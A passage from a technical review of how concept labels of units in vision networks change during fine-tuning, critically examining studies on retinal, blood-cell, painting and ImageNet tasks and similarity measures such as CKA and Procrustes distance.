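It is hard to say whether 54% is a lot of labels to survive, because some units would keep their label by chance, particularly in a layer where many units are labelled "dog". Others would lose it even if the network had hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues don't report a control in which the ImageNet network is trained a little longer on ImageNet and labelled again. If 95% of the labels stayed the same in that control, most of the changes during fine-tuning on Places would be due to the new task, but if only 60% did, the new task would explain very little.

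Their percentages also cover units that may never have had a clear concept. The 139 unchanged and 117 changed units add up to the whole layer, so the count apparently includes units whose best label fell below the usual cutoff. People who judged the same layer of a scene-trained AlexNet found 194 of its 256 units interpretable. A change of label may mean nothing for the remaining quarter.

A unit's label can change even if the network does not. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) drew 100 random samples with replacement from the probing set, each as large as the original, and used each one to relabel the units of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Some units received several different labels. Network dissection gave more consistent labels than CLIP-Dissect, possibly because it uses the location of a concept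 within the image.

They also derived how the error in a unit's score shrinks as the probing set grows. The best label is safe if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice this error. Take again the unit with an IoU of 0.06 for "dog" and 0.05 for "dotted", and treat each image as one sample. For IoU, the error is at most

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

where |C| is the number of candidate concepts, δ is the accepted probability of a mistake, and n is the number of images that either activate the unit or contain the concept. With Broden's 1,197 concepts and δ = 0.05, bringing r down to 0.005 takes about 216,000 images, while Broden has about 63,000. The formula allows for the worst case, so such a label may be stable in practice, but it comes with no guarantee.

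Yan and colleagues suggest giving each unit a set of labels instead of one, adding the most frequent labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 samples. A study of fine-tuning could then apply a stricter test, counting a unit as changed only if its sets before and after fine-tuning share no label. It would also need to use one labelling method throughout, because different methods can give the same unit different labels. Khan and colleagues found that network dissection labelled one unit of a scene network "amphitheatre", whereas CLIP-Dissect labelled it as a texture.

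Units' concept labels also change during ordinary training on a single task. When Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet on scenes from random weights, two units detected roads before they detected cars and aeroplanes. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether units shifted from textures or materials to objects during this training, and found no evidence that they did.

The closest substitute for the missing control comes from research on pruning, which removes weights from a network to make it smaller. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights from a ResNet-50, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network on ImageNet, so the task never changed. After they had removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those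 had the same concept as before. Together, these figures imply that roughly 55% of the original interpretable units kept their concept.

That is close to the figure for AlexNet's move from ImageNet to Places, but the match is probably a coincidence. Frankle and Bau removed most of the weights and retrained almost from the start, which is much harsher than fine-tuning. The networks also differ, and they started only from units with a clear concept. Still, their result shows that almost half the labels in a network can change or disappear while it keeps doing the same task. They also found that pruning disturbed object and scene concepts more than simpler ones. If a network loses object concepts after fine-tuning, the reason could therefore be that these concepts are easily disturbed, whatever the target task.

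A direct control could be run with little compute by fine-tuning the pretrained network on ImageNet itself, with the same learning rate and number of steps as the run on the new task, and comparing which units keep their labels in each run.

### Features instead of units

No later study appears to have repeated the AlexNet count on a modern vision transformer. Dorszewski and colleagues came close in 2025, when they labelled the units of three transformers before and after fine-tuning, but they report only totals for each category, not whether each unit kept its concept. Their published labels may make it possible to check this.

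Other recent work has mostly stopped tracking single units, because one unit often responds to several concepts. A common alternative is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given image.

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) used this list of features both to guide fine-tuning and to examine the result. The training method penalised the model for adding or removing features. The fine-tuned model kept most of the original features and gave more weight to those that suited the task. The penalty is partly responsible for this outcome, so the result shows that a model can adapt mainly by re-weighting existing features, but not that it would do so without the penalty. A comparison model, trained only to stay close to the original,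 shared fewer features with it, even though both models arranged images almost exactly as the original did.

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) studies fine-tuning without such a penalty. The model was DINOv3, a vision transformer pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned to recognise individual animals. A linear probe could predict an animal's sex from the original model's activations about as well as from the fine-tuned model's, so fine-tuning had not created this concept. But the direction the probe used changed. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after fine-tuning, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last.

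A probe's direction can change even when a layer has transformed its activations but kept the information, so the 0.25 alone doesn't show that the last layer replaced its concept of sex. The study therefore tested whether probes trained on one model worked on the other. It concluded that fine-tuning largely preserved the concept through most of the network and reshaped it near the output. This agrees with the pictures from InceptionV1, where the largest changes also came near the top. In the terms used for single units, the network adjusted an existing concept, though any particular unit may have started or stopped contributing to it.

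A concept can also move to another layer. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed sparse features through the 12 layers of a small transformer as it trained on ImageNet from random weights. They compared features by how they ranked the same images, without using labels. Features that moved usually went to earlier layers, by about two and a half layers on average where the movement was strongest. Most of this movement happened early in training, and the deeper layers settled first. They leave fine-tuning to future work, but if it has a similar effect, a unit in a later layer may lose its concept because an earlier layer now detects it. A study of only the later layer would record this as a loss.

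Their way of comparing features would also work for single units. If a unit's label changed only because its two best concepts were nearly tied, the rank correlation between its activations before and after fine-tuning would probably still be close to 1, showing that the unit had changed little.

Language models offer a rough comparison. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) identified the word or word fragment that each neuron of a certain type most strongly promotes in Llama 3.1 8B, then did the same in the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The word or fragment was unchanged for 75.4% of the neurons, including one for "dog". This figure isn't directly comparable to the 54% in AlexNet, because these labels describe a neuron's effect on the output, while the labels in image networks describe what activates a unit.

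## Whether object concepts give way to textures

The claim that object units give way to texture units comes from the last of four case studies by Khan and colleagues, who built Concept-Monitor to follow a network's units during training. The first three covered ordinary training on scenes, pruning, and adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. They added the fourth, a retinal study, in an appendix to show that the method also works on medical data. It has no control, probably because they did not set out to test a theory about textures.

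### The retinal network

The network was a ResNet-34 with a new linear layer for the retinopathy grades. It reached 72.77% accuracy after training on the APTOS photographs. Khan and colleagues labelled the units of "layer 4", the last of four stages of convolutional layers, taking both the probing images and the list of words from Broden. They show results for epochs 0, 5 and 29, where an epoch is one pass through the training images.

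At epoch 0, the units had varied labels, many of them for objects. As training went on, more units responded to dots and patterns. Object and scene units became fewer, while texture and material units stayed level or increased. By epoch 29, most "interpretable" units (those whose best label scored above a cutoff) were texture units. Khan and colleagues chart the percentage in each category but don't give the counts.

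They also show the images that most strongly activated some of the units. The units shown at each epoch are those with the highest label scores at that epoch, so the images for epochs 0 and 29 may belong to different units. A unit that detected dots from the start could have risen to the top of the ranking once the dog units dropped out. The study describes the layer as a whole and doesn't establish that any particular unit changed from detecting an object to detecting a texture.

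The comparison may also not start from the pretrained network. Khan and colleagues treat epoch 0 as that network, but in their other case studies "epoch 0" means the end of the first pass through the data. If it means the same here, the network had already changed by the first measurement.

The study by Khan and colleagues also appears in Khan's 2023 master's thesis, which moves it from the appendix to the main text. The results and figures are the same. The thesis adds no repeat runs or control tasks, and no later version seems to either, so the evidence is still a single reported run.

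### Units as points among words

Concept-Monitor also gives each unit a position in a space of word meanings. The text half of CLIP turns each Broden word w into a vector f(w). The labelling method gives unit n a score simₙ(w) for each word, and the unit's position is a weighted average of the word vectors:

uₙ = Σ λₙ(w) · f(w), with λₙ(w) = exp(simₙ(w)/T) / Σ exp(simₙ(v)/T)

The first sum is over all words w. The sum in the denominator is over all words v, which makes the weights λ add up to one. The temperature T controls how much the best-matching words dominate. Suppose a unit scores 0.30 for "dog", 0.28 for "cat" and zero for Broden's other 1,195 labels. With T = 0.01, "dog" gets 88% of the weight and "cat" 12%. With T = 0.1, "dog" gets less than 2%, and the unit is close to the average of all the words.

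Measuring distance has an advantage over counting labels, because it treats a change from "dog" to "cat" as smaller than a change from "dog" to "dotted". Khan and colleagues report that the average distance between pairs of units fell from 0.735 to 0.726 during retinal fine-tuning, which they take as confirmation that the network was focusing more on texture.

The fall is only 1.2%, and even a larger fall would support that conclusion only weakly. Units also move closer together if they all come to detect dogs. They can even move closer together by losing their concepts. When a unit's scores for all words become similar, its weights even out and it moves towards the average of the vocabulary. The size of the fall also depends on T, which makes it hard to judge. Khan and colleagues used 0.01 in one case study and 0.1 in two others, but don't give a value for the retinal network.

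Their other results give a rough idea of the noise. They measured "anchor distance", the average distance from each Broden word to its nearest unit, which is lower when the units cover more of the vocabulary. It was 0.38 for a well-trained scene network and 0.47 for one ruined by a high learning rate. In a separate set of trained networks, it was 0.39 ± 0.007 for a ResNet-18 and 0.31 ± 0.003 for a ResNet-50, so each varied by about 1% to 2%. Snapshots from one run should vary less than separate runs, and the two distances measure different things, but a change of 1.2% is still too small to interpret without repeat runs.

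Khan and colleagues also interpret falling concept diversity in two ways. They say it indicates a problem with training when they introduce the method, but they interpret it as successful adaptation to the task in the retinal study, where anchor distance rose and the units moved closer together. Either interpretation could be right, and the distances can't show which.

### From labels to reliance on texture

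The conclusion that the network learned to rely on texture needs all of the following to be true:

- Layer 4 lost object and scene units, and kept or gained texture and material units.
- A unit's response to everyday images shows what it detects in retinal photographs.
- Learning to grade retinopathy caused the change.
- The new labels refer to textures in the retina, not to small objects.
- The network's grades depend on the units with these labels.

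The changes in the category percentages support the claim that object and scene units are lost. The top-activating images and the distances add less evidence than they appear to, because all three measures come from the same units, probing images and label scores, so an error in the labels would affect them all. Everyday images also may not reliably show what a retinal network detects.

The study can't show that learning the grades caused the change, because it has no comparison task. Object concepts may be easier to disturb, as Frankle and Bau found when they pruned a network. Units also seem to get texture labels before they specialise. In the case study on scenes, Khan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights, and after one epoch its units responded to lines, patterns and textures, and none had an object or scene label. A unit in the retinal network might therefore have acquired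 a texture label just by losing its response to dogs.

Fine-tuning the network on the retinal photographs with randomly shuffled grades would be a useful control, in addition to a run on ordinary photographs. If object labels disappeared just as quickly with shuffled grades, the usefulness of textures for grading could not explain the loss.

Unit categories can also change without a new task. Khan and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used adversarial training for only one of them. The adversarially trained network had 30 colour units in layer 4, while the other had 2. It also had fewer object units, with 1 for dogs compared with 15 in the other network, 3 for cars compared with 11, and 3 for cats compared with 10. Both networks used the same images and classes, so the difference came from the training method.

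The description of the retinal setup doesn't give the learning rate or make clear which weights changed. If training changed only the last stage, the units in layer 4 were recombining unchanged ImageNet features. If it changed every layer, a unit in layer 4 could have lost its concept because its inputs changed, even if its own weights barely did.

The step from labels to grades is the least supported, because Khan and colleagues didn't test it. Another of their experiments suggests caution, since a network can evidently have a third fewer interpretable units and perform just as well. When they trained a ResNet-50 on scenes with an additional objective that rewarded a wide range of concepts, the average number of interpretable units in layer 4 fell from 544 to 361, while accuracy went from 49.12% to 49.32%.

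### Counts and shares

Most interpretable units were texture units at epoch 29, but that doesn't mean the number of texture units grew. Suppose a layer has 60 object units and 40 texture units, and fine-tuning leaves 30 object units and the same 40 texture units. The texture share rises from 40% to 57%. If fine-tuning instead left 25 object units and 35 texture units, the share would rise to 58% even though the number of texture units fell.

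The texture share rises whenever object units decline by a larger proportion than texture units. Texture units could therefore become the majority because object units turned into texture units, because object units lost any clear concept while texture units stayed as they were, or because unlabelled units became texture detectors.

Khan and colleagues state that texture and material units "either remain the same or increase", which leaves open whether texture units increased in number. They have better evidence that object and scene units were lost than that texture units were gained. To settle the question, a study would have to report the number of units in each category before and after fine-tuning, including units with no reliable label, and how many of the original object units ended up in each category.

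### Dots and lesions

The word "dotted" means something different in a retinal photograph than in Broden. A texture is a pattern that looks much the same across a region, like the dots on a fabric, and no single dot matters much. In a retinal photograph, a dot can be a microaneurysm, a small swelling in a blood vessel. To a doctor grading the photograph, a microaneurysm is an object, because it has a location and an edge, and a single one can be a sign of disease.

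Khan and colleagues name dots as a key feature of the retinal photographs and treat the dot-detecting units as evidence of a focus on texture. But a unit that detects microaneurysms could also be labelled "dotted", because Broden has no label for them. Units that detect bleeding or fatty deposits could likewise be labelled as "patterns", since these are irregular patches that resemble no everyday object. Some of the new texture units could therefore be detecting the objects that define the disease.

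Researchers could test this ambiguity directly by showing the units a retinal photograph with one artificial dot, then the same photograph with a regular field of dots. A lesion detector should respond strongly to the single dot, and its activation map should peak there. A texture detector should respond much more to the field than to the single dot. Researchers could also compare the units' activation maps with experts' outlines of lesions, which already exist for some retinal collections.

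Broden also has no category for shape. If a unit learns the outline of something that doesn't appear in everyday photographs, the method must label it with a word from another category. Texture words are the most likely to fit, because they can describe unfamiliar things. Some shift towards texture labels on medical images is therefore to be expected, whatever the units have learned.

### Blood cells and birds

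Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks on two different tasks, a comparison the retinal study lacks. The tasks were recognising 200 species of bird and distinguishing eight types of blood cell in microscope images. The bird images resemble many images in the pretraining collections, but the blood cell images do not.

They fine-tuned three vision transformers for up to 10,000 steps each, with 32 images per step. The first had been trained on ImageNet's labels, the second was CLIP's image encoder, and the third was DINOv2, which had been trained on 142 million images without labels. Accuracy on the birds was 84%, 80% and 87% respectively, and accuracy on the blood cells was 98% or 99% for all three.

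On the blood cells, the average shares of colour and texture labels across the three networks rose, while the shares for objects and machines, natural elements and organisms, and activities all fell. On the birds, the colour share also rose, but the share of textures and materials stayed about level. The share for natural elements and organisms, the category that includes animals, rose slightly, and the shares for the remaining categories fell.

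The comparison suggests that fine-tuning doesn't favour textures in general. The networks, labelling method and training procedure were the same for both tasks, but texture labels became more common only on the blood cells. Colour labels became more common on both tasks, perhaps because colour is useful for both birds and stained cells. But colour is also the simplest category and dominates the earliest layers, so the increase on two different tasks could be a side effect of fine-tuning.

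The reason for the difference in textures is less certain. Dorszewski and colleagues think networks shift towards the concepts that a task requires and lose the others. But the blood-cell images are much further from the pretraining images, and the labels changed more overall. If a larger change to the network destroys more object concepts, textures would make up a larger share of the concepts even if they didn't help to recognise cells. Dorszewski and colleagues expected colour and shape to matter most for this task, but their list of categories, like Broden's, has no shape category.

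The networks also differed in ways that the averages don't show. On the birds, CLIP gained many labels for natural elements and organisms in its late layers, while the other two networks barely changed. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that those two could already distinguish animals well. They describe DINOv2 as the network that changed least, but this holds mainly for the birds. On the blood cells, their breakdown by network shows that DINOv2 shifted strongly towards colours and textures.

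Fine-tuning also reduced the number of different concepts in the late layers, as Szabó and colleagues saw on small collections. This loss of variety is a separate finding from a shift to textures, and it is an average across tasks that had different effects on textures.

### A threshold that moves with the layer

Dorszewski and colleagues count only units whose label scores above the average for their layer. That average can change during fine-tuning, which affects the shares.

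If all the object units and half of the texture units in the earlier layer of 60 object units and 40 texture units score 0.20, and the other texture units score 0.16, the average score is 0.192. The count then includes all 60 object units but only 20 texture units, so the texture share is 25%.

Now suppose fine-tuning lowers the score of 30 object units to 0.08 and leaves every other unit unchanged. The average drops to 0.156, so the 20 texture units that score 0.16 now count, while the 30 weakened object units no longer do. This leaves 30 object units and 40 texture units. The texture share rises to 57% and the number of texture units counted doubles, although none of the texture units has changed.

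With a fixed threshold of 0.15, the same layer would have gone from 60 object units and 40 texture units to 30 and 40. The texture share would still have risen, from 40% to 57%, but the number of texture units would correctly have stayed the same. A moving threshold can therefore make a loss of object units look like a gain in texture units.

Dorszewski and colleagues checked their results with a fixed threshold and report that the fine-tuning analysis did not change, so the moving threshold alone is unlikely to have produced the shift on blood cells. But even with a fixed threshold, the texture share can rise without any new texture units.

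Their categories also differ from Broden's. Dorszewski and colleagues sorted 1,450 words into categories with the help of two chatbots and corrected the results by hand. A dog is an object in Broden, but they would count it under natural elements and organisms, so it makes sense to combine objects with natural elements when comparing their study with the retinal one. Both categories declined on the blood cells, as in the retinal network, but on the birds one fell and the other rose slightly.

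### Breast tissue under the microscope

An earlier study of a medical network reached a similar result without using concept labels. *Visualizing and Interpreting Feature Reuse of Pretrained CNNs for Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Muller, 2019) fine-tuned InceptionV3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, to tell tumour from normal tissue. The training images were 24,775 small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, taken to check whether breast cancer had spread. The network was 87% accurate on 2,274 other patches.

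Graziani and colleagues used activation maximisation to create a picture for each channel before and after fine-tuning. Simple textures and patterns survived in the early layers, but the complex collages of object-like shapes in the deep layers disappeared. They note that an earlier study of cell images had found the same loss.

This supports the idea that object concepts disappear when a network learns a medical task, and it doesn't depend on Broden or a list of words. But a channel might still respond to a dog even if activation maximisation no longer finds a dog-like picture for it. For the fine-tuned network, the procedure took up to 3,584 steps and what Graziani and colleagues call "tedious" adjustment of the settings to produce understandable pictures.

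They also measured how well each layer encoded texture. They calculated three standard statistics for each of 1,000 patches: how uniform the patch was, how much neighbouring pixels differed, and how well one pixel predicted the next. They then fitted a linear regression to predict each statistic from the layer's activations, and recorded R², the proportion of the variation explained. They did this at six depths in three versions of the network: one with random weights, the pretrained one and the fine-tuned one.

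The random network scored only slightly below the other two. Pretraining and fine-tuning raised R² and made it more consistent, but most of the information about texture was available before any training. Graziani and colleagues attribute this to the architecture. Sliding small filters over an image evidently yields a good deal of texture information even when the filters are random. The comparison suggests that fine-tuning does not teach the network about texture from scratch, and it is consistent with texture remaining after the object concepts have gone.

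Textures and small objects are also hard to tell apart in this study. Graziani and colleagues made heatmaps of what influenced the fine-tuned network's answers, and these highlighted cell nuclei with abnormal size, shape and texture. A nucleus is an object with an outline, but a patch contains so many that together they resemble a texture. The network may have been detecting abnormal nuclei one by one, even though the pictures that most activated its channels looked like repeated patterns.

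### ImageNet as the target task

Object and scene concepts can also become more prominent during fine-tuning. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) studied image networks pretrained on pairs of images and texts, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Because ImageNet was the target task, these networks were moving towards object classes instead of away from them.

Before fine-tuning, CLIP can classify images by comparing an image's vector with the vector of each class name, which is called zero-shot classification. OpenAI's base-sized transformer reached 68% accuracy on ImageNet zero-shot and 81% after fine-tuning.

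Crabbé and colleagues labelled directions instead of single units. A direction is a weighted mixture of units, and they chose the directions from the classifier's final linear layer. That layer is a matrix W, which turns an image's features h into a score for each class. A singular value decomposition breaks W into a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each vᵢ is a direction in feature space, uᵢ is the pattern of class scores it produces, and σᵢ is how strongly the layer amplifies that direction. To find the dominant direction, they multiplied σᵢ's share of the sum of all σ values by the average absolute cosine between vᵢ and the image features, so a direction ranks high if the images tend to align with it and the final layer amplifies it.

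They then tested which Broden concepts each direction could detect. For each concept, they took equal numbers of images with and without it, and checked whether the direction ranked those with the concept higher. They measured this with average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. They counted a concept as encoded if the score was 0.9 or above.

Crabbé and colleagues list the top concepts for 13 networks before and after fine-tuning. The concept that best matched the dominant direction was a texture in 7 networks before fine-tuning and in none afterwards. In two of OpenAI's zero-shot transformers, the best matches before fine-tuning were "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". Afterwards, the best match was "martial arts gym" in one and "tennis court" in the other. In a ResNet-50, the best match changed from "knitted" to "mountain pass".

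Six of the networks do not fit this pattern because their top concept before fine-tuning was already a concrete one, such as "ice cream parlor", "wheat field" or "jail cell". Most of the concepts after fine-tuning were scenes, which is a little surprising because the task consists mainly of objects. The shift was from textures to concrete concepts in general, and only sometimes to objects.

A change in the dominant direction doesn't necessarily mean the network's features changed. The zero-shot final layer consists of CLIP's vectors for the class names, and fine-tuning adapts the whole classifier to ImageNet, so the two versions can have different dominant directions even if their image features are identical. Each network also has hundreds of other directions, and in the zero-shot networks most directions encoded several concepts, often more than ten, so the best-matching concept is only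 one of those a direction encodes.

The number of different concepts fell here too. Crabbé and colleagues counted every Broden concept that at least one direction encoded. In CoCa, another kind of network pretrained on images and texts, the count dropped from 674 to 530 in a base-sized version and from 747 to 629 in a large one. The loss of variety that Dorszewski and colleagues found on birds and blood cells therefore also occurred where the dominant concepts moved away from textures, so it seems to be more general than any shift towards textures.

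### A hundred generated tigers

In a small experiment, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) deliberately changed a network's concepts by fine-tuning it. Their paper, *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, examined how GoogLeNet, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, recognised tigers. Their method generates images of possible concepts and searches for the concepts that matter most to the network.

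They scored each concept with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which finds the direction in a layer that separates pictures of the concept from random pictures. The score is the share of tiger images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for "tiger". A score of 1 means the step would raise the output for every image, though perhaps only a little.

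The pretrained network scored 0.66 for both "orange black and white" and "orange and black", and 0.62 for "blurry image", which corresponded to the background. Taparia and colleagues generated 100 tiger pictures based on the two colour concepts and fine-tuned the network on them. Both colour concepts rose to 1.0, and the search found a new concept, "whiskers". Accuracy stayed similar, at 65.6%. They conclude that the network now looked only at the tiger and not at the background.

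One class and 100 synthetic images are too little evidence for that conclusion. TCAV measures only how often a concept helps, so a rise from 0.66 to 1.0 doesn't show how much more the output depends on colour. The search also adjusts the image generator to produce pictures with high scores. Taparia and colleagues ran it again after fine-tuning, so the "orange and black" pictures in the two tests may have differed. The researchers also report no comparison with 100 ordinary photographs of tigers.

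Both a colour pattern (orange and black stripes) and a part of an animal (whiskers) became more important after fine-tuning, so the result isn't clearly a shift towards either textures or objects. The new concepts all appear in the images used for fine-tuning.

### Direction of change by task

The results from all three medical tasks suggest that fine-tuned networks lose object concepts, while textures gain at least in relative terms. The tasks with ordinary photographs don't show this pattern. The AlexNet studied by Zhou and colleagues detected more kinds of object after fine-tuning on scenes. So the retinal result probably holds for some other medical images, but not for fine-tuning in general.

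However, medical images contain no everyday objects and also look very different from ordinary photographs, and either difference could explain the loss of object concepts. Fine-tuning on photographs of fabrics would help to separate the two explanations, because the images would look ordinary but the task would depend on texture. Fine-tuning on line drawings of animals would test the opposite case, in which the images look unfamiliar but the task depends on objects. If the network also lost its object units on the drawings, the unfamiliar look of the images would be the better explanation.

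| Target task | Network | Method | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading retinopathy (Khan and colleagues) | ResNet-34 | Unit labels from Broden, one run | Fewer object and scene units; texture and material units level or rising |
| Blood cells (Dorszewski and colleagues) | Three vision transformers | Share of unit labels in each category | Colours and textures up; objects, natural elements and activities down |
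| Tumours in lymph nodes (Graziani and colleagues) | InceptionV3 | Pictures from activation maximisation | Object-like shapes gone from deep layers; simple textures kept in early layers |
| Bird species (Dorszewski and colleagues) | Three vision transformers | Share of unit labels in each category | Colours up; textures level; natural elements slightly up |
| Scenes (Zhou and colleagues) | AlexNet | Number of different object concepts | Down at first, then up |
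| ImageNet classes (Crabbé and colleagues) | 13 image-text networks | Best-matching concept in the dominant direction | From textures in 7 networks to textures in none |
| Generated tigers (Taparia and colleagues) | GoogLeNet | TCAV scores for one class | Two colour patterns up; "whiskers" newly found |

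## How far each layer moves from its pretrained state

Label counts can't show whether medical networks lose object concepts because the medical images contain no everyday objects or because those images look unfamiliar. Geometric measures don't use labels. A researcher runs the same images through the network before and after fine-tuning, records one layer's activations each time, and calculates how much the arrangement of the images in the layer's activations has changed. This gives one number per layer, which can show where the network changes most and whether unfamiliar images cause larger changes.

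### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed what has become the usual measure, linear CKA. Let X be a table of the pretrained layer's activations, with one row per image and one column per unit, and let Y be the same table for the fine-tuned layer. First subtract each column's average from its entries. Then

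CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX multiplies one fine-tuned unit's activations by one pretrained unit's, image by image, and adds up the products. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator also equals the overlap between two tables of similarities between images, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which is why the score describes how a layer arranges images.

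The earlier example of a dog detector and a dot detector shows how the formula works. Fine-tuning rotates the two units' activations, a and b, to (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and a researcher records the activations for four images before and after. The table adds 1.4 to the second unit's activations after fine-tuning to avoid negative values, but subtracting the averages cancels this.

| Image | Unit 1 before | Unit 2 before | Unit 1 after | Unit 2 after |
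|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain brown dog | 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Dalmatian | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Dotted fabric | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

With the averages subtracted, the columns before fine-tuning are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1). After fine-tuning, they are (0, 1.41, 0, −1.41) and (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). The entries of YᵀX are 2.83, 2.83, 2.83 and −2.83, and their squares add up to 32. ‖XᵀX‖ and ‖YᵀY‖ are both √32, so their product, the denominator, is also 32 and CKA is exactly 1.

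Both units have changed, however. Unit 1 used to respond equally to both dogs and now responds more to the Dalmatian. Unit 2 used to respond to dots, but it now responds most to the plain dog and not at all to the dotted fabric. It has changed from a texture unit into something close to an object unit, but this doesn't affect CKA. The random rotation that removed most of the unique detectors from an AlexNet layer would also have left CKA at 1.

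A score below 1 doesn't show the direction of change either. CKA would be 16/(√32 × 4), or about 0.71, whether fine-tuning silenced the dog detector and left the dot detector alone or did the reverse. So no CKA score can show that objects gave way to textures.

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to be unaffected by rotations of a layer's activations because they were comparing networks trained from different random weights, whose units don't correspond. They rejected measures that are also unaffected by unequal stretching of the axes, since these give the same score to every layer with at least as many units as there are images. After fine-tuning, a network's units still correspond to those of the pretrained network, but CKA doesn't use this correspondence.

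### Procrustes distance and shape metrics

Procrustes distance also treats rotated layers as identical, but it involves fitting one layer to the other. The researcher treats the images as two clouds of points, one from each layer, centres both clouds, scales them to the same overall size, and rotates or reflects one until its points lie as close as possible to their partners in the other. The distance is the sum of the squared gaps that remain. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, give a formula that finds it without trying every rotation. In the notation used for CKA it is

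d = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖*

where ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For clouds scaled to size 1, d runs from 0 to 2. In the four-image example, it is 0 after the rotation and 0.59 if either unit goes silent.

A layer's activations usually vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along the others, so the large directions dominate both CKA and Procrustes distance. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of measures that can reduce this dominance by whitening, which means rescaling the activations until they vary equally in every direction. In the partial-whitening shape metric, a setting α controls the amount of whitening, from complete at α = 0 to none at α = 1. The researcher then finds the best rotation, as in Procrustes distance, and reports the angle that remains between the two layers, which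 is 0 when they have the same shape.

Unlike CKA, these metrics also obey the triangle inequality. For example, if two fine-tuned networks each lie within 0.2 of the pretrained one, they can't be more than 0.4 apart. That makes it safer to compare several fine-tuned networks with one another.

### Paintings

Paintings differ moderately from ImageNet images, since they show people, buildings and trees but in unfamiliar colours and textures. Gonthier, Gousseau and Ladjal (2020), in *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained InceptionV1 on three collections of paintings. RASTA, the largest, has 80,000 paintings in 25 styles. The other two are a set of 8,629 British paintings labelled for ten common objects, and IconArt, which has 5,955 paintings labelled for seven subjects, such as angels.

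After fine-tuning on RASTA, CKA with the pretrained network fell with depth, with the early layers hardly changed and the last layers changed most. The average was 0.77, compared with about 0.9 after fine-tuning on either of the small collections alone. When Gonthier and colleagues fine-tuned on RASTA first and then on a small collection, the average fell a little further, to 0.73 for IconArt and 0.76 for the British paintings.

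RASTA's lower score may reflect longer training, rather than show that recognising styles requires more new features than recognising objects. RASTA is roughly ten times larger than the other collections, so the network probably trained on it for many more steps, and the convolutional weights moved eight or nine times as far from their starting values. Gonthier and colleagues note that CKA was higher for paintings than in an earlier study of X-rays, and infer that paintings are closer to natural photographs. This fits the idea that unfamiliar images cause larger changes, although the comparison is rough because it spans two separate studies.

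They also measured each channel's change separately. For every channel, they found the 100 training images that activated it most before fine-tuning and the 100 that activated it most afterwards, then counted the images on both lists. With about 70,000 images, two unrelated lists would share 0.14 images on average. The overlap was often far higher, but it fell steadily with depth, as CKA did. For example, one channel that responded to arches had 46 images on both lists, and after fine-tuning it responded more strongly to larger arches.

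Some channels in the middle layers learned concepts suited to paintings. One that had responded to a flower-like shape came to respond to pediments, the triangular gables on building fronts. Others came to respond to blue mountains or to red and blue drapery, and the top images for drapery included many figures in blue dresses. These clear new detectors matched parts of buildings, landscape and cloth, although styles might seem to depend mainly on brushwork and colour. But Gonthier and colleagues picked these channels as examples, and they warn that others barely changed or had no clear meaning.

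In the highest layers, channels came to respond to whole styles. The top images for one channel were mostly ukiyo-e, a style of Japanese woodblock print, and those for another were mostly Renaissance paintings. Pictures made by activation maximisation gave no visual clue to either style. Broden has no label for ukiyo-e, so the first channel might well have been classed as a texture.

Gonthier and colleagues fine-tuned the network twice with each of five groups of settings. Depending on the run, the same channel came to respond to houses, flowers, a mixture of the two, or abstract patterns. Even two runs with identical settings differed, because each began with a new random head and used the images in a different order. The channel responded only to buildings in one of these runs, but also to colourful flowers in the other.

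Yet CKA was higher between fine-tuned networks than between a fine-tuned network and the pretrained one. The fine-tuned networks had similar geometry but different concepts in individual channels, much as in the rotation example. A second run of the retinal study could therefore easily give many units different labels, even if the share of texture units was the same.

### Animals, scenes and fruit

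In *An Empirical Study of Feature Dynamics During Fine-tuning*, Behzadi-Khormouji, De Roeck and Oramas (2024) fine-tuned three ImageNet-pretrained convolutional networks on each of three tasks: recognising animals (which ImageNet also contains), 15 types of scene, and fruit photographed on a plain white background. They measured change repeatedly during training, using Procrustes distance and the partial-whitening metric. They applied these measures to each channel's maps separately and then averaged over the layer, so their results depend more on individual units than a layer-wide CKA score does.

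The table gives the average distance from the pretrained network during training. Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues don't say which of the two measures these averages come from.

| Network | Animals | Scenes | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.345 | 0.330 | 0.921 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.436 | 0.576 | 0.796 |
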